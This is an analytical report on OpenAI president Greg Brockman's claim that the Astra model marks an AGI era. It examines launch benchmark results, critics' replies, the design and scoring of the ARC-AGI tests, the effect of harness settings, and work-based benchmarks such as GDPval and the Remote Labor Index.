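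A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. Earlier models handled long jobs by repeatedly summarising what had happened so far, which could lose the reason a particular fix had failed. OpenAI says that in Codex, its coding tool, Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier text. The feature was experimental at launch. Notes can preserve facts and instructions, but it is less clear that they can preserve a skill that takes practice, and continual learning is one of the abilities Demis Hassabis says today's systems lack.

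At the briefing, Brockman also gave Astra's ability to use a computer as a reason. In the interview he explains why he thinks this matters so much. For about two years, developers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI to use, and many programs offer no way to connect. A model that reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard can in principle use anything a person can, so Brockman calls it "almost this universal connector". He says OpenAI had this idea in November 2015, before the company had properly started.

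This is a reasonable argument about breadth, since much office work takes place inside software. But a model that can open every program may not be good at the work done in it. Forlini also notes that Anthropic began a public trial of computer use in 2024, so Astra was not the first model with this ability. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2. If computer use began the AGI era, a lead of 2.4 points is a weak reason to date it from Astra.

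Brockman himself pointed out that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. The government review before the release was voluntary and did not depend on whether anyone called the model AGI. Because the remark had few consequences, listeners have less reason to treat it as a considered finding.

### The evidence OpenAI published at launch

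OpenAI published a lot of evidence about Astra but did not present the results as proof of AGI. The table shows some of these results, along with the best score that OpenAI listed for another developer's model.

| Test | Field | Astra | Best listed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 97.6% | Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline set | Computer use | 72.6% | Claude Opus 5, 70.2% |
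| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3% | Claude Opus 5, 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | Claude Fable 5.1, 31.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Coding | 53.3% | Claude Fable 5, 53.5% |
| ExploitBench | Cybersecurity | 100% | Claude Opus 5, 70% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic questions | 57.2% | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.0% |
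| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several fields combined | 61.2 | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.7 |

Astra led on most of the tests OpenAI listed, by a wide margin in mathematics, but trailed at least one Claude model on five. OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, though it was slightly behind on three of the six coding measures in the same post. Trailing on some tests doesn't rule out AGI, because a model can meet a standard without being the best at everything. But anyone who thinks these scores make Astra AGI has to explain why Claude Fable 5.1, which scored higher on the combined index, wasn't AGI already.

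The post also describes two results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. The other result improved a term that had stood for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. Very few people could do either, so both results are strong evidence of mathematical ability, but they are little evidence of how Astra would handle a difficult customer or a week of bookkeeping.

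OpenAI demonstrated the everyday uses. In one video, according to Fried, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. The company also said Astra could lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return from a wage statement. A demonstration shows that the model has completed a task at least once, but not how often it succeeds, and the developer chooses which attempts to present. Forlini described the voice-control video given to reporters as seamless but staged.

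Astra's cybersecurity results varied greatly with the choice of test. It scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which checks whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI acknowledged the concern that models might have seen these older flaws during training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, all from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on that version. The drop doesn't prove that the original score came from memory, because some of the newer flaws may not allow the kind of attack the test requires. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Still, a reader who saw only the 100 per cent score would have badly overestimated how reliably Astra can attack unfamiliar software.

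Forlini's press report gives Astra 100 per cent on the cybersecurity test ExploitGym, but that score is from a different test, ExploitBench. The release post gives 42.4 per cent for ExploitGym.

The testing conditions also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI reported each model's best score at any level of effort, and ran its own models in a research environment or through its developer interface, where results can differ slightly from ChatGPT's. It ran the ExploitBench and ExploitGym tests without the safeguards that make the public version refuse such tasks. The OSWorld score includes credit for partly finished tasks, so Astra probably completed less than 72.6 per cent of the tasks. Outsiders can't repeat the company's internal tests of design, data science and database work.

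The biggest gap in the launch evidence is that it rarely compares Astra with humans, which both of OpenAI's definitions of AGI require. Nearly every figure compares Astra with another AI model. The launch table gives no human score for AutomationBench, so Astra's 41.4 per cent could be better or worse than an office worker's score. The main exception is ARC-AGI-3, which tests play in unfamiliar games rather than paid work. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on it in OpenAI's setup and 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's standard setup.

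TechRepublic noted that OpenAI also left GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable work, out of the launch materials. The Charter defines AGI in terms of such work, so a GDPval score would have been more relevant to Brockman's claim than a perfect score at attacking software. OpenAI's president therefore declared an AGI era without a score from the company's most relevant test, though the omission is not evidence that Astra did badly on it. On several of the work-related tests that OpenAI did publish, Astra failed around half of the tasks.

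### Which system the results belong to

Five days after the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A stronger internal model had found the proof. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra then formalised the proof, rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step, and verified the result.

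Astra's formalisation of such a difficult proof is impressive, but it does not show that Astra could have discovered the proof alone. The discovery is evidence about the internal model and how OpenAI used it. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Because the announcement came so soon after Brockman's and Huang's statements, it was easy to count the proof in Astra's favour. AGI Society warns against this, because abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them.

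How much the proof matters therefore depends on the claim. Huang's post was about Astra, so the proof supports it only slightly. Brockman's "we're there" could refer to OpenAI as a whole, including models it had not released. The proof is better evidence for that broader claim, but outsiders could not test whether the internal model was equally capable outside mathematics.

The launch results have a smaller version of this problem. OpenAI says that Astra "helped" establish the new bound on prime gaps, which leaves open how much of the work was Astra's. A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by saying which model produced a result, with what tools, how many copies and how much human help. For some older tests of intelligence, including Turing's imitation game, AGI Society's comparison uses evidence from previous GPT models because nobody had published a result for Astra. This evidence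 is suggestive, since a newer model usually keeps its predecessor's abilities, but it comes from a different system.

### How researchers and critics replied

Four days after the launch, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which it fails, but he didn't name one. Such a failure would refute the claim that Astra matches every human cognitive ability, which is close to Hassabis's standard. It wouldn't necessarily refute the claim that Astra meets the Charter's standard, because a system could beat people at most paid work and still fail at a children's puzzle.

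Walsh also objected to relying on ARC-AGI-3, which Brockman had announced was "now saturated". He said it measures how well a system reasons about and adapts to new situations, and human intelligence includes much more. He doubts there will ever be a single test for an intelligence described as "general". The ARC Prize foundation supported his objection by saying that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

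Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, criticised both of OpenAI's definitions. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the Charter's wording puts productivity ahead of care, responsibility and ethical judgement. She found much the same gaps in the phrase "generally smarter than humans" as Aguilera Briones had found in similar wording. She thinks people moved far too quickly from scores on particular tests to talk of an AGI era.

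Brockman had already conceded part of this when he told Stratechery that people have their own definitions. He lets everyone use their own standard, while Johnson says that without a stable definition and a way to measure it, the public evidence can't establish that Astra is AGI. She is right, but the same reasoning also counts against confidently denying that it is. Her argument is strongest as a case for requiring speakers to choose a definition before they announce a result.

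AGI Society, which runs a research conference on AGI, similarly complained that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. Some of these need a body, such as the one named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. No score from the launch is relevant to that test. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, so people would still argue about which tests should count even if they had a complete set of results.

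Gary Marcus answered Huang with a standard he had set earlier with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They had listed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of an AI's generality. They did not choose the tasks in response to Astra's scores, and anyone who gets the model to complete eight of them can prove Marcus wrong.

M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and investor, argued that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. He found OpenAI "flippant" for announcing AGI alongside a product when nothing would change overnight, and complained that his computer still couldn't arrange his mother's journey home from the airport. He thought another detail from the briefing might be far more important than the declaration. Astra was the first OpenAI release for which earlier models had played a significant part in supervising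 the training. If AI systems become steadily better at building their successors, progress could speed up a great deal, whether or not people agree to call any of them AGI.

### After the launch

AGI Society's comparison of 10 September, a week after the launch, still attributed the claim to Brockman and Huang as individuals. OpenAI had not by then supplied the definition or threshold that would have made Brockman's opinion a company finding.

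The leaders of competing laboratories also did not decide whether to declare AGI on scores alone. Anthropic, Google and Meta all updated their leading models in the same week, Fried reports, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on the combined index in OpenAI's own table. But Anthropic's leaders prefer other terms to AGI, and Hassabis was still forecasting AGI in October 2026 rather than declaring it.

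## The ARC-AGI tests and what their makers say a high score means

ARC-AGI-3, which Greg Brockman called "now saturated", is the third test in a series that grew out of François Chollet's 2019 paper on intelligence as efficiency in learning. Suppose Ana and Ben play a card game equally well, but Ana learned it by watching three hands and Ben by playing for three years. If neither had played anything like it before, Ana is more intelligent by Chollet's standard.

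A test built on this idea needs tasks that nobody could have practised, and test-takers who start from much the same knowledge. The ARC-AGI tests therefore avoid language and specialist facts. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the games in the third test assume only what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects hold together, that a shape has an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some things act with a purpose. The designers also avoided conventions such as green meaning "go".

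### From grid puzzles to games

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid.

An invented puzzle in this format might first show a closed blue ring on a black background, with the area inside the ring turning red. The second example has two blue rings, one closed and one with a cell missing, and only the closed ring turns red inside. The test grid has three rings of different sizes, one of them broken, and the solver must draw the whole output grid. "Fill every ring" fits the first example but not the second, so the solver needs a better rule, such as "fill any enclosed area". Memorising that rule won't help with the next puzzle, which has a different one.

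People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in March 2025. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grids, but its tasks combine several rules. In a harder version of the ring puzzle, the colour of the filling might depend on how many cells the ring has, and the solver might have to fill the rings in a certain order.

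ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a few controls, and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

In one public game, code-named cd82, one control turns a container and another dips it in paint. A picture in the top-left corner shows the pattern to reproduce. Players have to discover that they must turn the container before dipping it, because its direction determines which side gets the paint. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels.

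Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on one ARC-AGI-3 game. By its fourth step it knew which control turned a container, and by its sixth it had seen the paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes this as the most common failure in 160 recorded games: the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out the rule of the game. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Pong. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Acting on that belief no longer worked on the second level, and Opus never recovered.

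### The scoring rule and the human baseline

For each level, the scorers divide the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the AI took, then square the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets one hundredth of the credit for that level. Later levels count for more because a player can sometimes get through the easy first level by luck. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, for a total of 15.

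Suppose an AI matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. It scores 1 on each of the first two levels, 0.25 on each of the next two, and 0 on the last:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 4.75 ÷ 15, or about 32 per cent.

Without the squaring, the AI would have scored 43 per cent. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit, which can offset a weak level, but an AI that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10 ÷ 15, or 67 per cent, on the game. The score for the whole test is the average over all the games.

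The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation tested in San Francisco. It didn't tell them that the games had anything to do with AI. It paid them about $130 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they solved. Most games had about ten players, who each tried the game once. For every level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Until April 2026, it was the second-best player's count, which a single lucky choice early in a level could distort.

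ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says "Humans score 100%" because the foundation kept a game if at least two people had solved it. A typical person does much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the game in only 145 attempts, or 42 per cent. The public games are easier than the private ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent.

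The baseline for each level excludes people who gave up on it, so an AI that scores 100 per cent has matched the typical successful player on every level. That is a higher standard than average adult ability, and an AI as good as the average tester at learning new games could still score around 50 per cent.

### The o3 result of December 2024

Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for four years, going from 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 and reported a score of 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent when o3 used about 172 times as much computing power.

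In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet calls the result a genuine breakthrough. He suggests that earlier models fetched and applied patterns they had already learned, while o3 seemed to search through many possible chains of reasoning until it had put together a method for each puzzle. He presents this as speculation, because OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked.

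He still wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet." Even with the larger amount of computing power, o3 failed about 9 per cent of the public puzzles, although people found them straightforward. He also expected it to score under 30 per cent on the coming ARC-AGI-2, where he thought a smart person could score over 95 per cent without training. The foundation later estimated that the 87.5 per cent run cost $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would do the work for about $5.

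OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and the foundation hadn't tested a version without that training. OpenAI never released the preview as a product. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI said that the o3 it released in April 2025 could not use as much computing power per question as the preview. So when Tyler Cowen declared o3 to be AGI that month, he was using a different system from the preview that had earned the high scores.

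Models took less time to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 per cent by July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. But the foundation suspects that developers' models had seen large numbers of similar puzzles in training, whether or not anyone intended it. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC-AGI's number codes for colours in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the codes. A model trained on enough similar puzzles needs less of the adaptability that the test is supposed to measure. The foundation therefore made ARC-AGI-3's 110 private games unlike the public ones.

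### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5 per cent. By November, a version of Astra had a perfect score.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
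| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the October and November models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The best scores for Argon and both versions of Astra come from runs with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. The harness also affects which model leads. Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness but slightly behind it on the best listed scores.

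The foundation also runs an annual contest, which requires entrants to publish their code and run their systems offline. In the results of 4 December, four teams passed 85 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent. The previous year's winner had scored 24 per cent. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent, and the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed.

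The contest results are good evidence that a high score is not enough for AGI. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, higher than Astra's score with the Standard harness. Frieder compressed an openly available language model to fit the hardware and added software made for the contest. Frieder concludes that the result came from many separate design and training decisions rather than any single component. In Chollet's terms, some of the intelligence behind the score belongs to the developer.

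### Why Astra has two scores

Suppose a model playing the game cd82 has just worked out that the container's direction decides where the paint goes. With the Standard harness, it replies with its next move and any notes for later turns. The software makes the move, discards the private reasoning and sends back the new grid with the model's earlier replies. The model can carry on if it wrote "turn, then dip", but if it wrote only "dip", it has to work out the rest again, and each wasted move lowers its score.

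The older harness that OpenAI criticised in July 2026 dropped the reasoning and, once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest messages too. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so a little over 40 grids would fill that space, but a long game can take hundreds of moves.

The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI offers to every developer. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that the foundation can't read, and it summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. The model can therefore continue with a plan it has already made.

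ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. The 99.9 per cent adapter score came from a lower level called "high", where the Standard score was 54.8 per cent. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

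With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and 35.2 per cent with the Standard harness. With reasoning switched on at low effort, its Standard score was only about half that, at 17.5 per cent. This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons more in its visible reply, which the Standard harness preserves.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to a comparison that spread after the launch, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, because only Astra had the adapter. But the title overstates the harness's role. When OpenAI gave Sol the same two features, its score on the easier public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Those features alone can't produce a score near 100, so most of the remaining difference must come from the model.

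### Which harness is fair

The foundation uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the test with that harness. Its president, Gregory Kamradt, argued in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that smarter models need less of a harness, and that "AGI is not going to need a harness at all."

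He had reason to worry about harnesses designed for the test. In an early trial, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. With this method, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99 per cent on the public games, though the team reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better score. The team had given the models a good method for solving the games without changing the models themselves.

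The Provider Adapter doesn't supply a method. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet made this distinction himself after OpenAI complained in July. He ruled out harnesses made for the test but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester states the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that companies are harder to compare when each uses its own settings.

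The adapter score is also the better one to compare with people's scores. The human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, and a person who forgot it after every move would probably have done badly too. The adapter score is therefore better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies, and it also shows how well a model can write notes for a successor that remembers nothing else.

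With the adapter and the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and averaged 51.7 per cent fewer per level. ARC Prize concludes that Astra surpassed human parity by this measure. Some of Astra's notes were in a shorthand it made up during the game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which stood for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

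Cost doesn't count towards the score, but that run cost about $315 for each of the 55 private games in the set. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

The code libraries that impressed Forrester's analysts appear to come from a third setup, in which Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no computer to program and no scratch pad, so the foundation treats the results from this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

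### Whether the series can ever confirm AGI

The foundation says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, which it calls a moving target by definition. When models close the part of the gap that one test covers, the foundation looks for another part. It said before Astra's release that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, so it didn't invent this position to avoid an unwelcome result.

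Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the foundation hired for ARC-AGI-3, told Push to Talk that as long as the test was unsolved, "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI". This claim is too strong because it treats solving the test as necessary for AGI. GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly partly because the harness discarded its reasoning, so a low score can reflect the setup as well as the model. And if most human attempts at a game fail, a system can be as capable as an ordinary adult without solving every game. The scores below 1 per cent in March were still strong evidence against AGI because people did so much better, but a score of 60 per cent would have been much harder to interpret.

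Kamradt defended the series as a test of a falsifiable claim, that AGI doesn't exist because people can solve these problems and AI can't. Astra showed that AI can solve the ones in ARC-AGI-3. The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI, saying that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of the real world has neither. Chollet had gone further in 2024, when he said he didn't think o3 was AGI.

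In the o3 post, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Under this rule, the test designers would confirm AGI by trying and failing to make the next test, and no score on any single test could confirm it.

That standard is sensible, but no amount of searching can prove that such tasks are impossible to find. Designers who find none in one month may find one in the next. The rule would be easier to apply if the foundation said in advance how long a competent team should search, and with what budget, before it accepts that none are left. Without such a limit, the foundation can always say that AGI has not yet arrived.

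The time models take to do well on each test is also evidence of their progress. They took about six years to pass 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, at most 16 months on ARC-AGI-2 and a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3. Training on similar puzzles may have helped them do well on the second test sooner, and companies now give the series more attention than they did in 2019. Even so, if tasks that only people can do are getting harder for designers to find, and models learn to do them sooner, the number of such tasks is probably shrinking.

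The makers did not foresee how fast scores would rise. Chollet forecast only that ARC-AGI-2 would remain difficult for o3, and o3's successors passed 90 per cent within two years. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, the foundation expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than a person. It now says that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Donkers expected that only a completely new kind of system would solve the test, and doubted that a big laboratory could do it with money and computing power. Chollet did allow for a sudden rise in scores. In spring 2026 he said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By that standard Astra's result counts as real progress, but Chollet's statement falls short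 of the headline's claim that the test will warn when AGI arrives.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it targets an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. The foundation is also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself. These abilities are important, but it isn't obvious that regular people find such tasks easy. If most adults can't do ARC-AGI-4's tasks, an AI that fails them may still be as capable as most adults, and its failure would no longer show the kind of gap that Chollet described in 2024. The human results will therefore matter as much as the first AI scores.

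## What tests of knowledge, mathematics and paid work can show

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and a game on a coloured grid is a poor guide to whether a system can do such work. People who argue about AGI's arrival therefore also cite tests of expert knowledge, mathematics, office tasks and freelance projects. Scores on several of these tests have risen very fast. The tests' designers were usually more careful about what a high score would mean than the people who quote the scores.

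### Exam questions and research mathematics

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Nearly 1,000 specialists, mostly academics, contributed questions, each with a short answer that they already knew. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that leading models were scoring over 90 per cent on older tests such as MMLU, so those tests could no longer measure the models' progress.

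"Humanity's Last Exam" says that a high score on its test would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI. When the paper was published in January 2025, the best model scored 13.4 per cent, counting only the questions without images. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0 per cent, according to the table in OpenAI's post about Astra. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Fable had tools that the 2025 models lacked.

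The first scores were also low partly by design. Contributors tried each question on leading models before submitting it, and the organisers rejected any the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and human reviewers chose from those. A score near zero therefore showed that the filter had worked, and Phan and colleagues warned readers not to make much of small changes near zero.

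Most people could answer only a few of the questions outside their own field, so a low score can't show that a system falls short of an ordinary adult. In the launch results, the models were usually very confident in their wrong answers. That weakness would matter in almost any job, because a worker who can't tell when to ask for help is hard to leave unsupervised.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. OpenAI's post quotes Epoch's Greg Burnham as describing the "end of one era, start of another."

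The 2024 paper that introduced FrontierMath acknowledged that problems with automatically checkable answers don't test proof-writing or open-ended exploration, which are large parts of a mathematician's work. That limitation matters less now that AI systems have proved important theorems, including the Navier–Stokes result. Vellum, a software company, points out on its blog that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, by Epoch's account, has exclusive access to part of it. That access can't explain most of the rise in scores, because two of Anthropic's models scored 87.8 per cent without it. These scores are strong evidence of mathematical ability, but research mathematics is a tiny share of paid work.

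### Office tasks and freelance projects

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, wanted to measure what AI could do in the economy without waiting for statistics on its use. They selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US output, then the five or so mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, any files it needed and a finished product.

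Other professionals compared a model's work with the human's on 220 of these tasks, without being told which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the human's or better in 47.6 per cent of cases, the best result at launch. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues call the test a "limited, initial cut of knowledge work tasks". It leaves out manual work and tasks that require private personal data, a company's own software, a lot of unwritten know-how or conversation with other people.

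The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. The researchers bought past work from freelancers and kept 240 projects, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass, and the best agent at launch scored 2.5 per cent.

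That paper and GDPval both date from autumn 2025, and their headline figures were 2.5 and 47.6 per cent. Both tests count the AI's work as a success if it is at least as good as a professional's, so a stricter standard does not explain the gap. They tested different systems, but the larger difference was in the work. Mazeika and colleagues say that GDPval covers tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web research, which AI models already did well. Their own projects include a lot of 3D models, drawings and video, and the agent has to deliver the complete product.

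The newest results in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* are much higher. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent in July 2026, compared with 8.3 for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A Chinese press account, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), adds that US export controls interrupted Fable's test after 218 projects. If Fable had failed the remaining 22, its rate would still have been 14.6 per cent.

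| Test | What the AI does | Best score at launch | Later high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers closed academic questions | 13.4%, Jan 2025 | 65.0% with tools, Sept 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level problems | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, Sept 2026 |
| GDPval | Produces one work document or file | 47.6% wins or ties, autumn 2025 | 70.9% wins or ties, Dec 2025 |
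| Remote Labor Index | Completes a freelance project | 2.5%, Oct 2025 | 16.1%, July 2026 |

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra scored 72.6 per cent, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent, taking 75 minutes. People scored about 72 per cent on the first version of OSWorld in 2024, but that figure isn't a human baseline for version 2.0, which has different tasks and a different scoring rule.

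### Which results bear on the Charter's definition

Humanity's Last Exam is a good test of academic knowledge but a very poor test of the Charter's standard, because very few jobs consist of answering questions whose answers are already known. OSWorld 2.0 tests the ability to use computer software, which many jobs require. It can show that a system is able to use accounting software, but not that the accounts it produces are correct.

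GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come closest to testing the Charter's definition, and each covers a different part of it. GDPval bears on whether a system can "outperform" humans, because professionals compare AI and human work directly. However, a win rate that includes ties can pass 50 per cent without the AI being better at anything. The Remote Labor Index is a better test of whether a system is "highly autonomous". A rate of 16.1 per cent on that index is strong evidence that Fable 5, as tested in July, did not outperform people at most remote freelance work. It doesn't quite prove that Fable 5 fell short of the Charter's definition, because freelance projects are a small and unusual part of the economy.

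In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests for Epoch AI. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over whole digital professions. This judgement is compatible with Burnham's statement about the end of an era in mathematics.

OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials, as TechRepublic said and EconoTimes later noted in an October 2026 article on Astra's scores. None of the nine tables in the release post has a row for GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. The table headed "Professional" does include a test of transcribing printed string quartets, on which Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 and its predecessor scored 0.19.

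### Why a win rate is not a job

In a GDPval task, the model receives the full context, including the files and instructions on what to produce, and delivers its work once. A bookkeeper also has to notice that an invoice is missing, work out who might have it, ring the supplier, decide whether the report can wait, and explain the figures the next quarter.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested a small part of this difference. They shortened the requests to 42 per cent of their original length on average, leaving out hints such as where in the files to find a number or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Win rates also fell as tasks got longer, and were highest on those that take a professional less than two hours.

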